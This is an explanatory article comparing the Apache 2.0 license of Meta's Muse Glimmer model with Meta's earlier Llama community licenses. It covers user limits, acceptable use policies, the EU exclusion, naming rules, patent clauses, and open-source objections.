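# Apache 2.0 licensing of Muse Glimmer compared with Meta's Llama licenses

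## What Meta released in August 2026, and what a model license covers

Muse Glimmer is an AI model that Meta released on August 10, 2026. It accepts text and images, answers in text, and is small enough to run on a home computer with a good graphics card. Anyone can download it from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard software license that the Apache Software Foundation published in 2004. The license lets people use, change and resell a work with few conditions.

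The license drew attention because Meta had released its earlier downloadable language models, the Llama series, under licenses it wrote itself, which limited who could use the models and for what. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, a short post on a software developer's blog, welcomed the "clean" Apache license as a step up from "the janky Llama licenses of old". The change of license affects what people may lawfully do with the downloaded files, not the model itself.

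### The model and its files

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the model's predictions, and together they hold what the model has learned. With the weights and a program that can load them, a user can run the model or train it further. Muse Glimmer has about 29.6 billion weights, according to Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, its model card (the documentation page that accompanies a download). Most descriptions round this to 30 billion.

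An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, regardless of the license or what else the developer withholds. A closed model stays on the developer's own machines, and customers send it requests over the internet. Muse Spark, Meta's larger model, was closed when Glimmer came out. Raschka noted in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that people could use it only through Meta's paid API. The developer of a closed model can raise the price, change the rules or switch the model off. Once a user has downloaded a model's weights, the developer loses most of that control and has to rely mainly on the license.

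Meta made Glimmer from Muse Spark by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Meta's technical report, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), describes the process. A language model scores every possible next word fragment. Meta recorded Muse Spark's 256 highest scores at each point in the training text and trained Glimmer to reproduce them. The scores contain more information than the text alone because they also show which other continuations were plausible. For the last 5% of this stage, Meta trained Glimmer on the text itself. Later, Glimmer generated its own answers and Muse Spark scored them fragment by fragment. Glimmer is a separate model with its own weights, so its Apache license grants no rights to Muse Spark.

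At full precision, each of the model's 29.6 billion weights takes up 16 bits, or two bytes, so together they take up roughly 59 billion bytes, or about 55 gigabytes as computers usually count memory. Verdict, a business technology site, reports that Meta said no consumer graphics card has that much memory. Meta therefore also published compressed versions, with the weights rounded to approximately 4 bits each. According to the model card, this reduces accuracy by 1% or less on average.

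The card ends with a list of what Meta released, all of it under Apache 2.0:

| Item | Approximate size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Full-precision weights | 55 GB | Research and further training |
| 4-bit weights, larger version | 19.7 GB | Running the model on a 32 GB graphics card |
| 4-bit weights, smaller version | 16.8 GB | Running the model on a 24 GB graphics card |
| Drafter | 1.6 GB (4-bit) | Optional; makes the model write faster |
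| Vision encoder | 1.4 GB (4-bit) | Needed for image input |

The drafter is a small companion model that predicts a block of upcoming text, which the main model then checks in one go. The vision encoder converts an image into a form the language model can process. Meta's technical report, dated eleven weeks after the release, has a shorter list that omits the vision encoder. The omission probably means little, because the card lists the encoder as an Apache-licensed item and counts its 1.8 billion weights among the 29.6 billion. Neither list includes the training data or training code.

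### What a license does

Copyright law gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute it. If a file is published online without a license, other people may have no right to build it into a product. A license is the owner's permission to do some of these things, usually with conditions.

An AI model's license can set conditions on who uses the model, based on company size or region of residence, for example, and on what they use it for. Developers who want to restrict uses often attach an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses that the license makes binding. A license can also set conditions on what people build from the model and how they distribute it. A permissive license sets few conditions. It lets people use, change and resell the model as long as they meet requirements such as keeping the copyright notices and passing on the license text. Apache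 2.0 and the shorter MIT license are among the best known permissive licenses.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data to change its behavior, as when a firm trains a general model on its own support tickets. A fine-tuned model still contains the original weights in altered form, so the terms of the original license normally still apply when the model is passed on. Fine-tuning also takes far more hardware than running a model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives one data-center graphics card with 80 GB of memory as the practical minimum for a light method, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to them. Retraining all the weights takes eight such cards. The freedom to modify Glimmer is therefore most useful to companies, laboratories, and people willing to rent the machines.

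A license can also restrict models that contain none of the original weights. If it forbids users from training other models on the original model's outputs, it prohibits distillation, at least for anyone who accepted the terms.

It is unclear how binding these license terms are. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights, since an automatic process sets them, not a human author. This is one reason a developer might use a gated download, which requires users to accept the terms or get the developer's approval first. A user who clicks "accept" has arguably made a contract, which can hold even where copyright does not. Gating also lets the developer know who has the model. Meta's instructions for Glimmer go straight to a download command, with no form to fill in.

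A license covers only what the owner releases, so choosing Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer's weights did not oblige Meta to publish the training data. How much a developer publishes is separate from how freely people may use it. Llama and Glimmer are both open-weight models, but their licenses set different terms for using the weights.

A model's license does not set the terms of a service built on the model. For example, NVIDIA (2026) offers Glimmer as an online trial. Its page lists Apache 2.0 as the license of the base model, but people who use the trial are subject to NVIDIA's trial terms and a separate NVIDIA model agreement. Anyone who wants only the Apache terms has to download the files from Meta.

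### The Open Source Definition

"Open source" has a more exact meaning than "permissive". The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit founded in 1998, maintains the Open Source Definition, a list of ten criteria for software licenses. It also approves the licenses that meet them. The definition is not legally binding, but most of the software industry treats it as the standard.

An open source license must let people give the software away or sell it without paying a royalty. The program must come with its source code, in the form a programmer would want for modifying it, and people must be allowed to distribute modified versions under the same terms. Everyone who receives a copy must automatically get the same rights. Those rights may not depend on the program remaining part of a particular product or on a particular technology, and the license may not impose conditions on other software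 distributed with the program.

Two of the criteria matter most for AI models. The license must not discriminate against any person or group, and it must not restrict anyone from using the program in a particular field. The definition gives bans on business use and genetic research as examples of forbidden restrictions. The motive for a restriction makes no difference, so a license fails whether it excludes the owner's largest competitors or weapons makers. A custom license with an acceptable use policy will therefore nearly always fail to meet the definition, even if the policy forbids only things that most people would want forbidden.

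The definition does allow conditions that apply to everyone equally. The GNU General Public License (GPL), for instance, requires people who distribute modified versions to release them under the same license. That is stricter than any condition in Apache 2.0, but OSI approves both. Every license commonly called permissive is looser than the GPL, but a license doesn't have to be permissive to meet the definition.

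The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has approved Apache 2.0, but its Open Source Definition was written for programs, and it is unclear what counts as a language model's source code. In practice people modify the weights, but Meta produced those weights from data and code it has not released. OSI published a separate Open Source AI Definition in 2024 to address this problem. Descriptions of Glimmer differ accordingly. Meta calls the model "open-source" in its report, and Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, wrote that Meta was "open sourcing the model weights", while Willison and Raschka used "open weights" and "open-weight".

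### From Llama to Muse Spark Open

Glimmer came at the end of a long gap in Meta's releases. The main events run as follows.

- **February 2023:** Meta announces the first Llama model and gives the weights to researchers who apply for them, for noncommercial use only.
- **July 2023:** Llama 2 appears under the first of Meta's "community licenses", which allow most commercial use.
- **April 2024:** Llama 3 follows, with several updates during the year.
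- **April 2025:** Meta releases the first Llama 4 models. In the summer it gathers its AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.
- **April 8, 2026:** The new division presents its first model in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*. Meta keeps the weights to itself.
- **August 10, 2026:** Meta releases Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0. On the same day, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026), it promises to open the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.
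- **October 15, 2026:** Meta publishes the weights of Muse Spark Open, which at 816 billion parameters is about 27 times the size of Glimmer. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its terms as the Muse Model License, a custom license with commercial conditions.

So the Apache license arrived with one model, and the next large release went back to terms of Meta's own.

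### In what sense Glimmer was a first

Meta had used Apache 2.0 for models before. It released the Segment Anything Model, which picks out the objects in a photograph, under that license in April 2023, and did the same with its successor, SAM 2, in July 2024. DINOv2, a model that turns images into numerical descriptions for other programs to use, had a noncommercial license when it was released in 2023, but Meta moved it to Apache 2.0 a few months later. Meta had also released a language model under a permissive license. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, released RoBERTa, which analyzes text and was never meant to hold a conversation, under the MIT license.

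Muse Glimmer came sixteen months after Llama 4, but Meta released the weights of another AI model, SAM 3, in November 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) put the launch more than a year after Meta's last open-source AI model. That is about right for large language models but wrong for AI models in general, at least if "open source" is used loosely enough to include Llama.

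Glimmer was the first Muse model with public weights, and the first of Meta's main models, from Llama to Muse, to be released under a standard permissive license. This may not signal a lasting change, because Meta released the image models SAM 2 and DINOv2 under Apache 2.0 but then wrote custom licenses for their successors, SAM 3 and DINOv3.

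## What the Llama licenses allowed and forbade

Meta's first Llama license allowed only research use. From Llama 2 onward, almost any company could build the models into its products for free, but the very largest needed Meta's permission, and every user had to avoid a list of forbidden uses. Meta kept both limits through Llama 4 but loosened some other terms and tightened others.

### The research license of 2023

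Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) gave preventing misuse as one reason for restricting the first LLaMA model. Meta decided case by case which applicants from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories could use it.

Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* let people who were given access copy, change and distribute the model solely for noncommercial research. They could not transfer this permission without Meta's written consent. The license banned military and nuclear uses, biometric processing and surveillance, including research on surveillance. It applied the same limits to the model's output, so a company could not put LLaMA's answers into a paid product even if a university had generated them under the license. Any breach ended the license automatically, and Meta could also end it at any time by giving notice.

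About a week after Meta announced the model, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download, and people who had never applied to Meta for access began running it.

### From Llama 2 to Llama 4

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) allowed commercial use and let users run, copy, modify and distribute Llama 2 worldwide without paying royalties. The first Llama license had covered only Meta's copyright, while this one covered Meta's "intellectual property or other rights". Users owned the changes they made. Meta could no longer end the license whenever it liked, but only if the user broke the terms, although a user who sued over Llama could also lose the license.

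Every license from Llama 2 to Llama 4 has the size limit, the binding use policy and the clause on lawsuits. The table shows the terms that changed.

| Version | Release date | Using outputs to train other models | Required label and name | Limit on EU users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 24, 2023 | Noncommercial research only | Copyright notice | None |
| Llama 2 | July 18, 2023 | Forbidden for other language models | Copyright notice | None |
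| Llama 3 | April 18, 2024 | Forbidden for other language models | "Built with Meta Llama 3"; new models' names start with "Llama 3" | None |
| Llama 3.1 | July 23, 2024 | Allowed, under the naming rule | "Built with Llama"; new models' names start with "Llama" | None |
| Llama 3.2 | September 25, 2024 | As in 3.1 | As in 3.1 | Multimodal models |
| Llama 3.3 | December 6, 2024 | As in 3.1 | As in 3.1 | Multimodal models, but the release had none |
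| Llama 4 | April 5, 2025 | As in 3.1 | As in 3.1 | Multimodal models, which means all of them |

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* (2024) and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) have the same clauses, apart from names, dates and web addresses. Meta put the limit on EU users in a separate document, the acceptable use policy, so anyone who compared only the agreements would miss it.

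### The 700-million-user clause

Section 2 of each community license requires a licensee to request a separate license from Meta if it and its affiliates together had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the version's release date. Meta may refuse for any reason. Although the section is headed "Additional Commercial Terms", a company over the limit has no rights under the community license until Meta agrees, even to use the model for research.

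The agreements do not define a monthly active user. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* counts people who use any of the licensee's products or services, including online services, software and hardware devices, whether or not they contain Llama. A phone maker with a billion customers would be over the limit even if it wanted to use the model only for an internal help desk.

Very few companies are that large. Daring Fireball's *Facebook Releases Llama 2* (2023) called the number "oddly specific" and described the license in its headline as open to everyone except really large rivals. Fortune (2023) also read the clause as an attempt to lock out competitors, and mentioned TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

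Users are counted once for each version. The count for Llama 2, released in July 2023, is from June 2023, as Fortune correctly reported, and the count for Llama 4 is from March 2025. Suppose a messaging company had 300 million users in March 2025, adopted Llama 4 that summer and grew to 900 million users by 2027. It could go on using Llama 4 without asking Meta, because Section 2 would not apply to it. A competitor that had 750 million users in March 2025 and then lost half of them would still need permission. A company founded after the release date had no users to count, so it can grow to any size without needing permission.

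Each new version requires a new count, so if Meta released another Llama model in 2027 with the same clause, the messaging company would need permission for that model but not for Llama 4.

The clause requires a separate license only from companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model, but many accounts get this wrong or leave it out. SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide* tells companies that pass 700 million users later to notify Meta and negotiate a license, which the agreement doesn't require. TechTarget gives the limit for Llama 4 as 700 million monthly users and adds that a commercial license is required "after that point", which suggests that a growing company could later need one. The headline of Belshaw's *Llama 3 is only free to use* describes the model as free "until" a company's users exceed the limit. The difference matters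 to a startup because, on the mistaken reading, it could grow to the point of needing Meta's permission to keep using its main model.

Takeovers are harder to judge. If a company that was over the limit on the release date buys a small company that uses Llama 4, the small company can argue that the two were not affiliates on that date. But because the buyer was already over the limit and the license is not transferable, it would be unwise for the buyer to put the model in its own products without asking Meta.

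Section 2 has only one exception, which covers a company that receives Llama inside a finished product for end users, such as an office program with a built-in assistant, and applies only to that product. Some very large companies also distribute Llama openly. Meta's FAQ lists Microsoft and Google among the cloud providers that host the models, presumably under separate agreements.

### The acceptable use policy

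A user who breaks the acceptable use policy breaks the license, and Meta may then terminate it. After termination the user must stop using the model and delete it.

Much of Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids things that are crimes almost everywhere, including terrorism, human trafficking, child abuse and fraud. It also forbids lawful uses of Llama 4 in the military, the nuclear industry, work with regulated drugs, and the operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technology or heavy machinery. The policy lists these under activities that risk death or injury, but it names whole industries, so a maker of crane software would have to consider whether its product counts as operating heavy machinery.

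Meta's FAQ gives the example of an electric company that runs the grid for the city of Burlington. The company may not use Llama to help manage the grid, but it may use Llama for its other work, such as drafting letters to customers. Anyone whose project the policy forbids can write to Meta, which considers requests case by case.

The policy also requires users to tell the people who use their systems about any known dangers, and it forbids presenting the model's output as human work. Users may not intentionally remove safety measures, which seems to cover fine-tuning the model to refuse fewer requests. Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2 also forbids interaction with outside tools designed for unlawful or harmful purposes, a rule absent from the *Use Policy* for Llama 3.1.

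The Llama licenses refer to Meta's acceptable use policy by its web address, where Meta keeps the "most recent copy". Neither the licenses nor the policy makes clear whether rules Meta adds there would bind someone who accepted an earlier version.

Enforcement is difficult. According to the FAQ, Meta cannot see what users type into a downloaded model or what the model produces, so it has to learn of violations from public evidence or people who report them. The policy includes an email address for reports.

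### Outputs, labels and the Llama name

Llama 2's license forbade using the model or its outputs to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives. A company could train its own fine-tuned version of Llama 2 on Llama 2's answers, but not a competitor's model or a new model of its own. The Llama 3 license had the same ban, with an exception for Llama 3 and its derivatives.

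Meta's FAQ describes this ban too broadly. It says the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses restricted training any other AI model, "LLM or otherwise", but the license text mentions only large language models. Someone who used Llama 2 to write photo captions and then trained an image classifier on them would have broken the rule as the FAQ describes it, but not the license.

Meta dropped the ban from the Llama 3.1 license in July 2024. Mitchell (2024), in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, marked up the changes between the two agreements and listed the deletion among the main ones. The change allowed Llama users to distill the models, but with a naming condition. Anyone who uses Llama 3.1 or a later version, or its outputs, to create or improve an AI model and then releases that model must begin its name with "Llama".

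The naming rule dates from Llama 3, but it originally covered only models made with Llama 3 itself, because that license banned training other language models on its outputs. The newer rule also covers models trained on Llama's outputs. In the FAQ's example, a developer uses the largest Llama 3.1 model to write training texts, then trains its own model on them. The developer has to call the new model "Llama Xxxx", even though it contains none of Llama's weights. The rule has no minimum amount, so it applies whether the model was trained on a thousand sentences from Llama or a billion. If the developer keeps the model to itself, it can choose any name.

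Open source licenses more often forbid other people's versions from using the original name than require it. A small research group may not mind advertising Llama, but a company that sells its own brand of AI probably will, so the naming rule discourages Meta's competitors from doing much of what the old ban prohibited.

However, the license binds people who use or distribute the "Llama Materials", which it defines as the models, software and documentation. The definition does not include outputs, so someone who has never used Llama but downloads a collection of its answers that another person published has probably not agreed to the license's terms.

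Under a separate requirement, developers of products that contain the model must supply a copy of the license and prominently display a "Built with Llama" label, for example on a website, in the product's interface or in its documentation. According to Meta's FAQ, a mention in the first few sentences of a blog post is acceptable, but one on the last page of a four-page article is not. Llama 3's license required the label on products that "use" the model. Meta changed the verb to "contain" in 3.1, which Mitchell described as tighter language. Developers whose products only send queries to someone else's copy of Llama now have a good argument that they need no label.

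### The exclusion of EU users

From Llama 3.2 on, the acceptable use policy withholds the license for multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from people domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. The policy does not give a reason, but Meta had announced in July 2024 that it would keep such models out of the EU because it found the regulatory environment unpredictable.

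The clause's wording stayed the same, but its effect depended on which models accepted images. Llama 3.2 included small text-only models, which Europeans could use. Llama 3.3 was text-only. When a user asked about the clause in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?* (ptrdvn), a discussion on the model's download page, Meta's team confirmed that the model handled only text, so the clause did not apply. All the Llama 4 models accept images, so European developers had no license for any of them.

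For use at work, the restriction depends on the company's location rather than the employee's. Meta's FAQ allows an EU resident who works for a company outside the EU to use the multimodal models on the job, but not for private projects. An engineer in Berlin could build on Llama 4 for an employer in Boston but not for one in Munich. The Boston company could sell the product throughout the EU, because the policy exempts end users. An EU subsidiary of the company could not help develop or distribute the product.

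Meta backed this clause with a technical barrier on Hugging Face. Durner, in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, quoted the Llama 3.2 pages' notice that Meta had disallowed access in the EU.

### Lawsuits and gated downloads

Section 5(c) of the community licenses ends a user's license if the user sues, claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe intellectual property the user owns. The license ends on the day the user files the suit. Counterclaims have the same effect.

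Authors and publishers have an obvious reason to worry about this clause, and several were already suing Meta over the text it had used for training, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. A newspaper that used Llama to search its archive would lose the right to use Llama if it sued Meta for training on its articles. The same would happen if it sued a different company over an article that Llama had reproduced, since the clause covers claims against "Meta or any entity". The Llama clause covers copyright as well as patents, while the similar provision in Apache 2.0 covers only patents. The same paragraph of the Llama license makes users bear Meta's costs if a third party sues Meta over their use of the model.

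Meta also required people to identify themselves to get the official downloads, though it stopped judging each person's project after the applications of 2023. The download page for Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2024) displays the full license and requires visitors to share their contact information with Meta.

Meta's download gate does little to control who has the model. Licensees may pass on copies without asking recipients for their names, as long as they include the license and the notice. The license is meant to bind those recipients too, because it treats any use of the model as acceptance. A court might give that less weight than a click on "I Accept".

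### What OSI and the Free Software Foundation objected to

Meta advertised Llama 2 as open source. Within days, the Open Source Initiative responded with *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* and asked Meta to correct itself. It objected to two parts of the license. The 700-million-user limit in section 2 discriminates against some users, which breaks point 5 of the Open Source Definition. The acceptable use policy restricts what people may do with the model, which breaks point 6.

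OSI objected to Meta calling Llama open source, but did not dispute its right to keep the model from competitors. It argued against use restrictions on the grounds that nobody can foresee all the good uses of a technology. The open source Linux kernel, for example, ended up in medical devices and rockets. OSI pointed out that the policy's items on controlled substances and critical infrastructure could block valuable work. It also objected to the rule that users must obey the law, because laws differ between countries and some are unjust.

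Others singled out the size limit in section 2. Slashdot's *Meta's Newly Released Large Language Model Llama-2 Is Not Open Source* quoted Karen Sandler, a lawyer who heads the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software projects. She judged that this section alone made the license neither free nor open source. The analyst Stephen O'Grady said, "Imagine if Linux was open source unless you worked at Facebook."

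In January 2025 the Free Software Foundation (FSF) reviewed the Llama 3.1 license, concluded that it is not a free software license, and advised people not to use it. The FSF is a nonprofit with its own standard, free software, which starts from "freedom 0", the freedom to run a program for any purpose. As quoted in Slashdot's *FSF* (2025), the FSF complained that the license gives Meta powers that belong to elected lawmakers. That objection fits the acceptable use policy, in which Meta decides which industries and activities are off limits. The FSF also faulted the license for not addressing the problems that machine learning poses for software freedom.

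The Open Source Initiative (OSI) agreed with the FSF soon afterwards in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. OSI found that the Llama 3 licenses fail freedom 0 and the same two points of its own definition as before, and it also objected to the exclusion of EU users.

The second statement is less careful than the first. OSI wrote that all the restrictions of the earlier licenses remained, but Meta had removed the ban on training other language models months before. OSI also wrote that the EU clause excluded everyone in the EU from using "the model", but the clause covers only multimodal models and exempts end users, and Llama 3.1 did not have it. Despite these errors, the license still fails the definition, because the user limit and the use policy are each enough to disqualify it. Llama 4 has both, and the OSAI Index (2025), a European database that rates the openness of AI models,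 lists Llama 4's license as one that OSI does not recognize as open.

### Meta's defense

Meta has defended calling Llama open source on three main grounds, one of which is the practical benefit. When Llama 2 came out, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that open source drives innovation because it lets many more developers build with new technology, Fortune reported. Llama did this for most developers, who could download the model, change it, sell what they made and keep their data away from Meta, all without paying.

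This is a good argument for releasing weights, but it does not answer the objection about discrimination. The Open Source Definition requires that everyone get the same rights, and free access for nearly everyone does not meet that requirement. Meta also left the exceptions out of its marketing. In January 2025, a Slashdot commenter copied a line from the Llama home page that invited people to "deploy anywhere" and listed Llama 3.2 among the models, although developers in the EU had no license for that version's multimodal models.

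Meta's second ground is safety. It says in its FAQ that the license balances open access with protections against misuse. That could justify much of the acceptable use policy, if a contract can deter criminals whom the law has not deterred. It cannot explain the 700-million-user clause, because a company with 800 million users is no more likely to build a weapon than one with 600 million, and is easier to watch. The old ban on training other language models also looks commercial, since Meta asked for brand recognition, not a safety measure, in exchange for dropping it.

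Meta's third argument is that no single definition of open source AI exists, and that earlier definitions, made for ordinary software, do not capture the complexity of AI models. Meta was responding to OSI's 2024 standard for AI, which also asks for information about training data. The Verge's *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition* (2024) reported that Llama did not meet the standard.

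This has some merit for training data, since people who favor open models disagree about how much a developer must publish. But OSI objected to Llama 2's license more than a year before it had an AI definition, and in 2025 it stressed that it did not need the new definition to judge Llama. Its two objections were to section 2 and the use policy, terms that would keep any software from being open source, whether or not it used AI.

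As of August 2026, Meta's FAQ includes the question "Are Llama models open source?" Meta answers that the models come under "a bespoke commercial license", without saying yes or no.

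## What Apache 2.0 changes for someone who uses Muse Glimmer

Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a license that many software projects have used since 2004. A company's lawyers have probably read it before, whereas each Llama license was new to them. SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* (2004), an entry in a public catalog of software licenses, contains the full text, which has nine numbered sections. The Apache Software Foundation wrote the license for programs, so some of its terms don't fit a file of weights well.

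### The rights Meta grants

Section 2 of the license gives users free, worldwide and permanent copyright permission to copy Glimmer, modify it, display or perform it in public, distribute it and sublicense it, which means granting the same rights to others under their own agreement. A user may therefore install the weights on any number of machines, compress them further, fine-tune them or merge them with another model's weights, and may sell the result.

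This list leaves out the verb "use", which comes first in Llama 4's. The omission does not restrict users, because copyright controls copying more than use, and the right to reproduce covers the copy a computer makes when it loads a model into memory.

Section 3 grants a patent license. Copyright permission alone could leave users liable for patent infringement, because a patent covers an invention however someone came to build it. Without the patent license, Meta could let people copy Glimmer and then charge them for a patented method that the model relies on. Section 3 prevents this by licensing every patent claim that Meta can license and that the released model "necessarily" infringes.

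The word "necessarily" limits the patent grant. Section 3 would cover any patent Meta had on the arrangement of Glimmer's layers, because nobody can run the model without using that arrangement. If Meta had patented the method it used to distill Glimmer from Muse Spark, a laboratory that copied the method to train a different model would have no license from Section 3, because running Glimmer doesn't use that method. Meta also cannot license patents that belong to other companies.

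A user who claims in court that Glimmer infringes a patent loses their own patent license for Glimmer on the day of filing, whoever the defendant is. The copyright license continues, so the user may keep the model but no longer has protection against Meta's patents. A newspaper that brought a copyright suit against Meta for training Glimmer on its articles could keep using Glimmer to search its archive. A similar suit over Llama 4 would end the newspaper's Llama 4 license, because that license has a broader clause on lawsuits.

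### What users owe in return

Section 4 requires anyone who passes the model on to include a copy of the license, state prominently in any modified files that they changed them, and keep the existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices. If the original came with a NOTICE text file, they must also reproduce the attributions in it. People don't normally read weight files directly, so for a fine-tuned model it is sensible to state the changes in both the file's metadata and the model card.

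All these duties apply only to someone who distributes copies of the model. A company that runs Glimmer on its own servers and sells the answers doesn't give its customers a copy, so it doesn't have to give them the license text or mention Meta. Llama 4's labeling rule does apply to such a company, because it covers anyone who makes available a product or service that contains the model.

People who modify Glimmer may keep the modified weights private. If they distribute them, they may set their own terms, including much stricter ones. The GPL would not allow those stricter terms. Redistributors can therefore add other agreements to an Apache-licensed model, as NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) does for the company's online trial. Those agreements bind only the redistributor's customers, who can always use Meta's files instead.

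Section 6 of Apache 2.0 grants no trademark rights beyond customary use of a name to describe where a work came from. A developer may describe a product as "fine-tuned from Muse Glimmer", but the license gives no permission to sell it as "Muse Glimmer Pro". By contrast, Llama 4's license requires developers to put the name "Llama" on models they make with it. Meta licenses the name only for that purpose, expects developers to follow its brand guidelines, and keeps any goodwill the name earns.

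Sections 7 and 8 of Apache 2.0 protect Meta, which supplies Glimmer "as is" and does not promise that the model works, that Meta holds all the rights in it, or that using it does not infringe anyone else's. Infringement is a real risk with a language model. Meta describes Glimmer's training data as a mix of publicly available material, data from third parties and information from its own products. If a court found that the weights contained someone's copyrighted text, a business that had built on Glimmer could not expect compensation from Meta.

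Llama 4's license has a similar disclaimer and extends it to the model's outputs. Apache 2.0's liability clause is harsher because it excludes damages of every kind, as far as the law allows, while Llama 4's excludes lost profits and indirect losses but does not mention ordinary direct damages. However, Llama users must cover Meta's costs when a third party sues over their use of the model. Apache 2.0 imposes a comparable duty only on redistributors who choose to offer a warranty, support or similar commitments. They may charge for these commitments, but must make them in their own name and shield Meta from any resulting claims.

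### What the license leaves out

Amanda Brock, who heads OpenUK, a British organization that promotes open technology, described Glimmer's license as free of "any commercial restrictions" (Saini, 2026, *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*). Apache 2.0 does not limit the size of the user's company, the country where the work takes place, or the purpose of the work, whether commercial or noncommercial.

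Apache 2.0 has no regional limit, which matters for developers based in the European Union. Because Glimmer accepts images, they would have had no license for it if Meta had carried over the regional rule in its Llama 4 policy. NVIDIA's page lists the model's deployment area as "Global".

Meta trained Glimmer to refuse harmful requests, but Apache 2.0 forbids no uses, so anyone with enough hardware can fine-tune those refusals away without breaching the license. Llama 4's policy forbids removing safety measures. Criminal law still applies to Glimmer's users, but Meta cannot withdraw the license from someone who commits fraud with the model. How much protection this gives up is debatable, because Meta cannot see what people do with downloaded Llama models either, and a license is unlikely to stop somebody planning a serious crime.

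Under Apache 2.0, Meta also cannot change the terms for copies it has already released. It can take the files down, release the next version on different terms or offer Glimmer under an additional license. People who already have the model keep their rights and can pass them on with each copy. Some lawyers question whether a license given for nothing in return can be irrevocable, even if its text says it is. But a business that had built a product relying on that text would have a strong argument against any attempt by Meta to revoke the license.

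The table compares the two licenses, with the relevant section numbers. For Llama 4 it includes the acceptable use policy (AUP), which is part of the agreement.

| Subject | Apache 2.0, for Muse Glimmer | Llama 4 Community License |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | No step required | Clicking "I Accept", or using or distributing the model (preamble) |
| Copyright | Copy, modify, distribute, sublicense (2) | Use, copy, modify, distribute; sublicensing not listed (1a) |
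| Patents | Express license for patents the model necessarily infringes (3) | No separate clause; covers Meta's rights "embodied in" the model (1a) |
| Duration | Permanent and irrevocable, except the patent license (2, 3) | Meta may end it for a breach; the user must then delete the model (6) |
| Large companies | No limit | Over 700 million monthly users at release: only with Meta's permission (2) |
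| Region | No limit | No license for people and companies based in the EU (AUP) |
| Forbidden uses | None | Long list, including lawful military and infrastructure work (1b, AUP) |
| Passing on copies | License text, existing notices, statement of changes (4) | License text, "Notice" file, "Built with Llama" label (1b) |
| Names | No right to Meta's names, except to describe origin (6) | Models made with Llama or its outputs must have names starting with "Llama" (1b) |
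| Training other models on outputs | Not mentioned | Allowed, under the naming rule (1b) |
| Suing over the model | A patent suit ends the patent license only (3) | A suit over any intellectual property ends the whole license (5c) |
| Warranty | None (7) | None, for the model or its outputs (3) |
| Meta's liability | Excludes all damages (8) | Excludes lost profits and indirect losses (4) |
| Covering others' legal costs | Only for those who offer a warranty or similar commitments (9) | For any third-party claim over the user's use (5c) |
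| Later changes | No provision | License points to the policy's web address, where Meta keeps the latest copy (1b, AUP) |
| Governing law | Not specified | California law and courts (7) |

The warranty and liability terms make little difference to most users, who bear the risk themselves under either license, but the terms on who may use the model, where, and for what purpose can rule out a project entirely.

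### Three users under both licenses

A startup in Munich could, for example, fine-tune Glimmer to help operators run road tunnels and sell copies of the modified model without Meta's approval. It would have to include the Apache license, state that it modified the weights and keep Meta's notices. It could choose its own product name and price, and forbid its customers to copy the modified version.

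A startup in the EU that wanted to build a tool for operating tunnels would have no license to use Llama 4. A startup in Boston would have one, but the Llama policy forbids using the model to operate critical infrastructure. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* includes tunnels, highways, bridges and utilities in that category. Licensees must also agree not to "allow others to use" the model for forbidden purposes, so the startup could not let its customers operate tunnels with it either. It could ask Meta for an exception, or sell tunnel operators a tool for some other task, such as writing job advertisements. Even then, the product would need a name beginning with "Llama", a "Built with Llama" label and a copy of Meta's agreement.

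A startup might prefer to train only a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged. Apache 2.0 does not count works that "remain separable" from the original as derivative works, so a startup that sold the add-on without Meta's weights could argue that it did not have to include any notices. That reading is untested for models, and including the notices is so easy that few businesses would want to risk a dispute. Llama 4's naming rule would probably apply even to a separate add-on, because it covers anyone who uses Llama to improve an AI model and then releases the result.

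The second user is a company that had 800 million monthly users when the model came out. Under Llama 4's license, it would need Meta's permission to use the model. Under Apache 2.0, it has the same rights as the startup. It could build Glimmer into a messaging app that competes with WhatsApp, or sell access to the model for less than Meta charges for Muse Spark, and Meta could not use the license to stop it.

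For a company this large, the patent clause matters most. Apache 2.0 treats a company and everything under common control with it as a single user, and owning half the shares is enough to establish control. If a subsidiary with patents on image recognition sued a cloud provider, claiming that Glimmer infringes them, the whole group would lose its patent license for Glimmer, including divisions that had no part in the lawsuit. The group could still sue Meta over anything else, such as a patent on headsets, without affecting its rights in the model.

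The third user, a laboratory, wants to train a rival model on a Meta model's answers. Llama 4's license allows this, but if the laboratory releases the new model, the model's name must begin with "Llama". Meta says in its FAQ that the model does not need the "Built with Llama" label because it may contain nothing of Llama itself.

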